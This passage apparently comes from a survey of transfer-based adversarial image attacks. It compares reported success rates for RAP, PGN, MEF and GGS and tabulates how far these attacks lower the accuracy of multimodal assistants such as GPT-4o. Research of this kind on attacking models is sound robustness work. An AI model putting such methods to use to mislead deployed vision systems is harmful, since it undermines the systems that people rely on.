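PGN's results vary by no more than 5 points, so they are fairly reliable. The first two papers disagree about RAP on the adversarially trained target, and the other two are also 27 points apart. Zhang and colleagues added momentum to RAP for a fairer comparison and still got a rate close to the lowest. RAP uses the most computation, so the uncertainty about how much that computation helps is a particular problem.

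A shared benchmark could reduce such disagreements by running every attack in the same code. Qiu and colleagues report that MEF ranks first among 22 gradient-based attacks on one such public benchmark, TransferAttack. They call this a third-party evaluation, which is true for MEF but not for PGN, because the group that hosts TransferAttack also hosts PGN's code. If anything, this makes the ranking of MEF above PGN more credible. However, a ranking by success rate doesn't show which attack uses its computation most efficiently unless the attacks have equal budgets.

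### Newer targets

Most targets in these experiments are convolutional networks from before 2020, and even the transformers and perceptron networks date from around 2021. The extra computation helps unevenly on these later networks. When Qiu and colleagues doubled MEF's steps on ResNet-50, the success rate rose from 63.3% to 71.1% on the transformer PiT-S, but only from 46.0% to 46.9% on ViT-L/32.

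The GGS paper also tested multimodal assistants from three companies. These assistants are much newer than the classifiers, and the attacks on them used a ResNet-50, an Inception v3 and a ViT-B together as surrogates. The table shows the percentage of images that the assistants still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Images | GPT-4o | Average over five assistants |
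|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 77.1 | 79.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 77.0 | 74.7 |
| VMI-FGSM | 68.8 | 70.0 |
| RAP | 64.3 | 65.5 |
| PGN | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| GGS | 43.1 | 47.5 |

MI-FGSM had almost no effect on GPT-4o, while PGN lowered its accuracy by 21 percentage points and GGS by 34. Sampling nearby points therefore also helps against systems very different from the surrogates. GPT-4o still classified nearly half the images correctly under the strongest attack, unlike many of the older classifiers. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, and success against it is weak evidence of how well these attacks would work on them.
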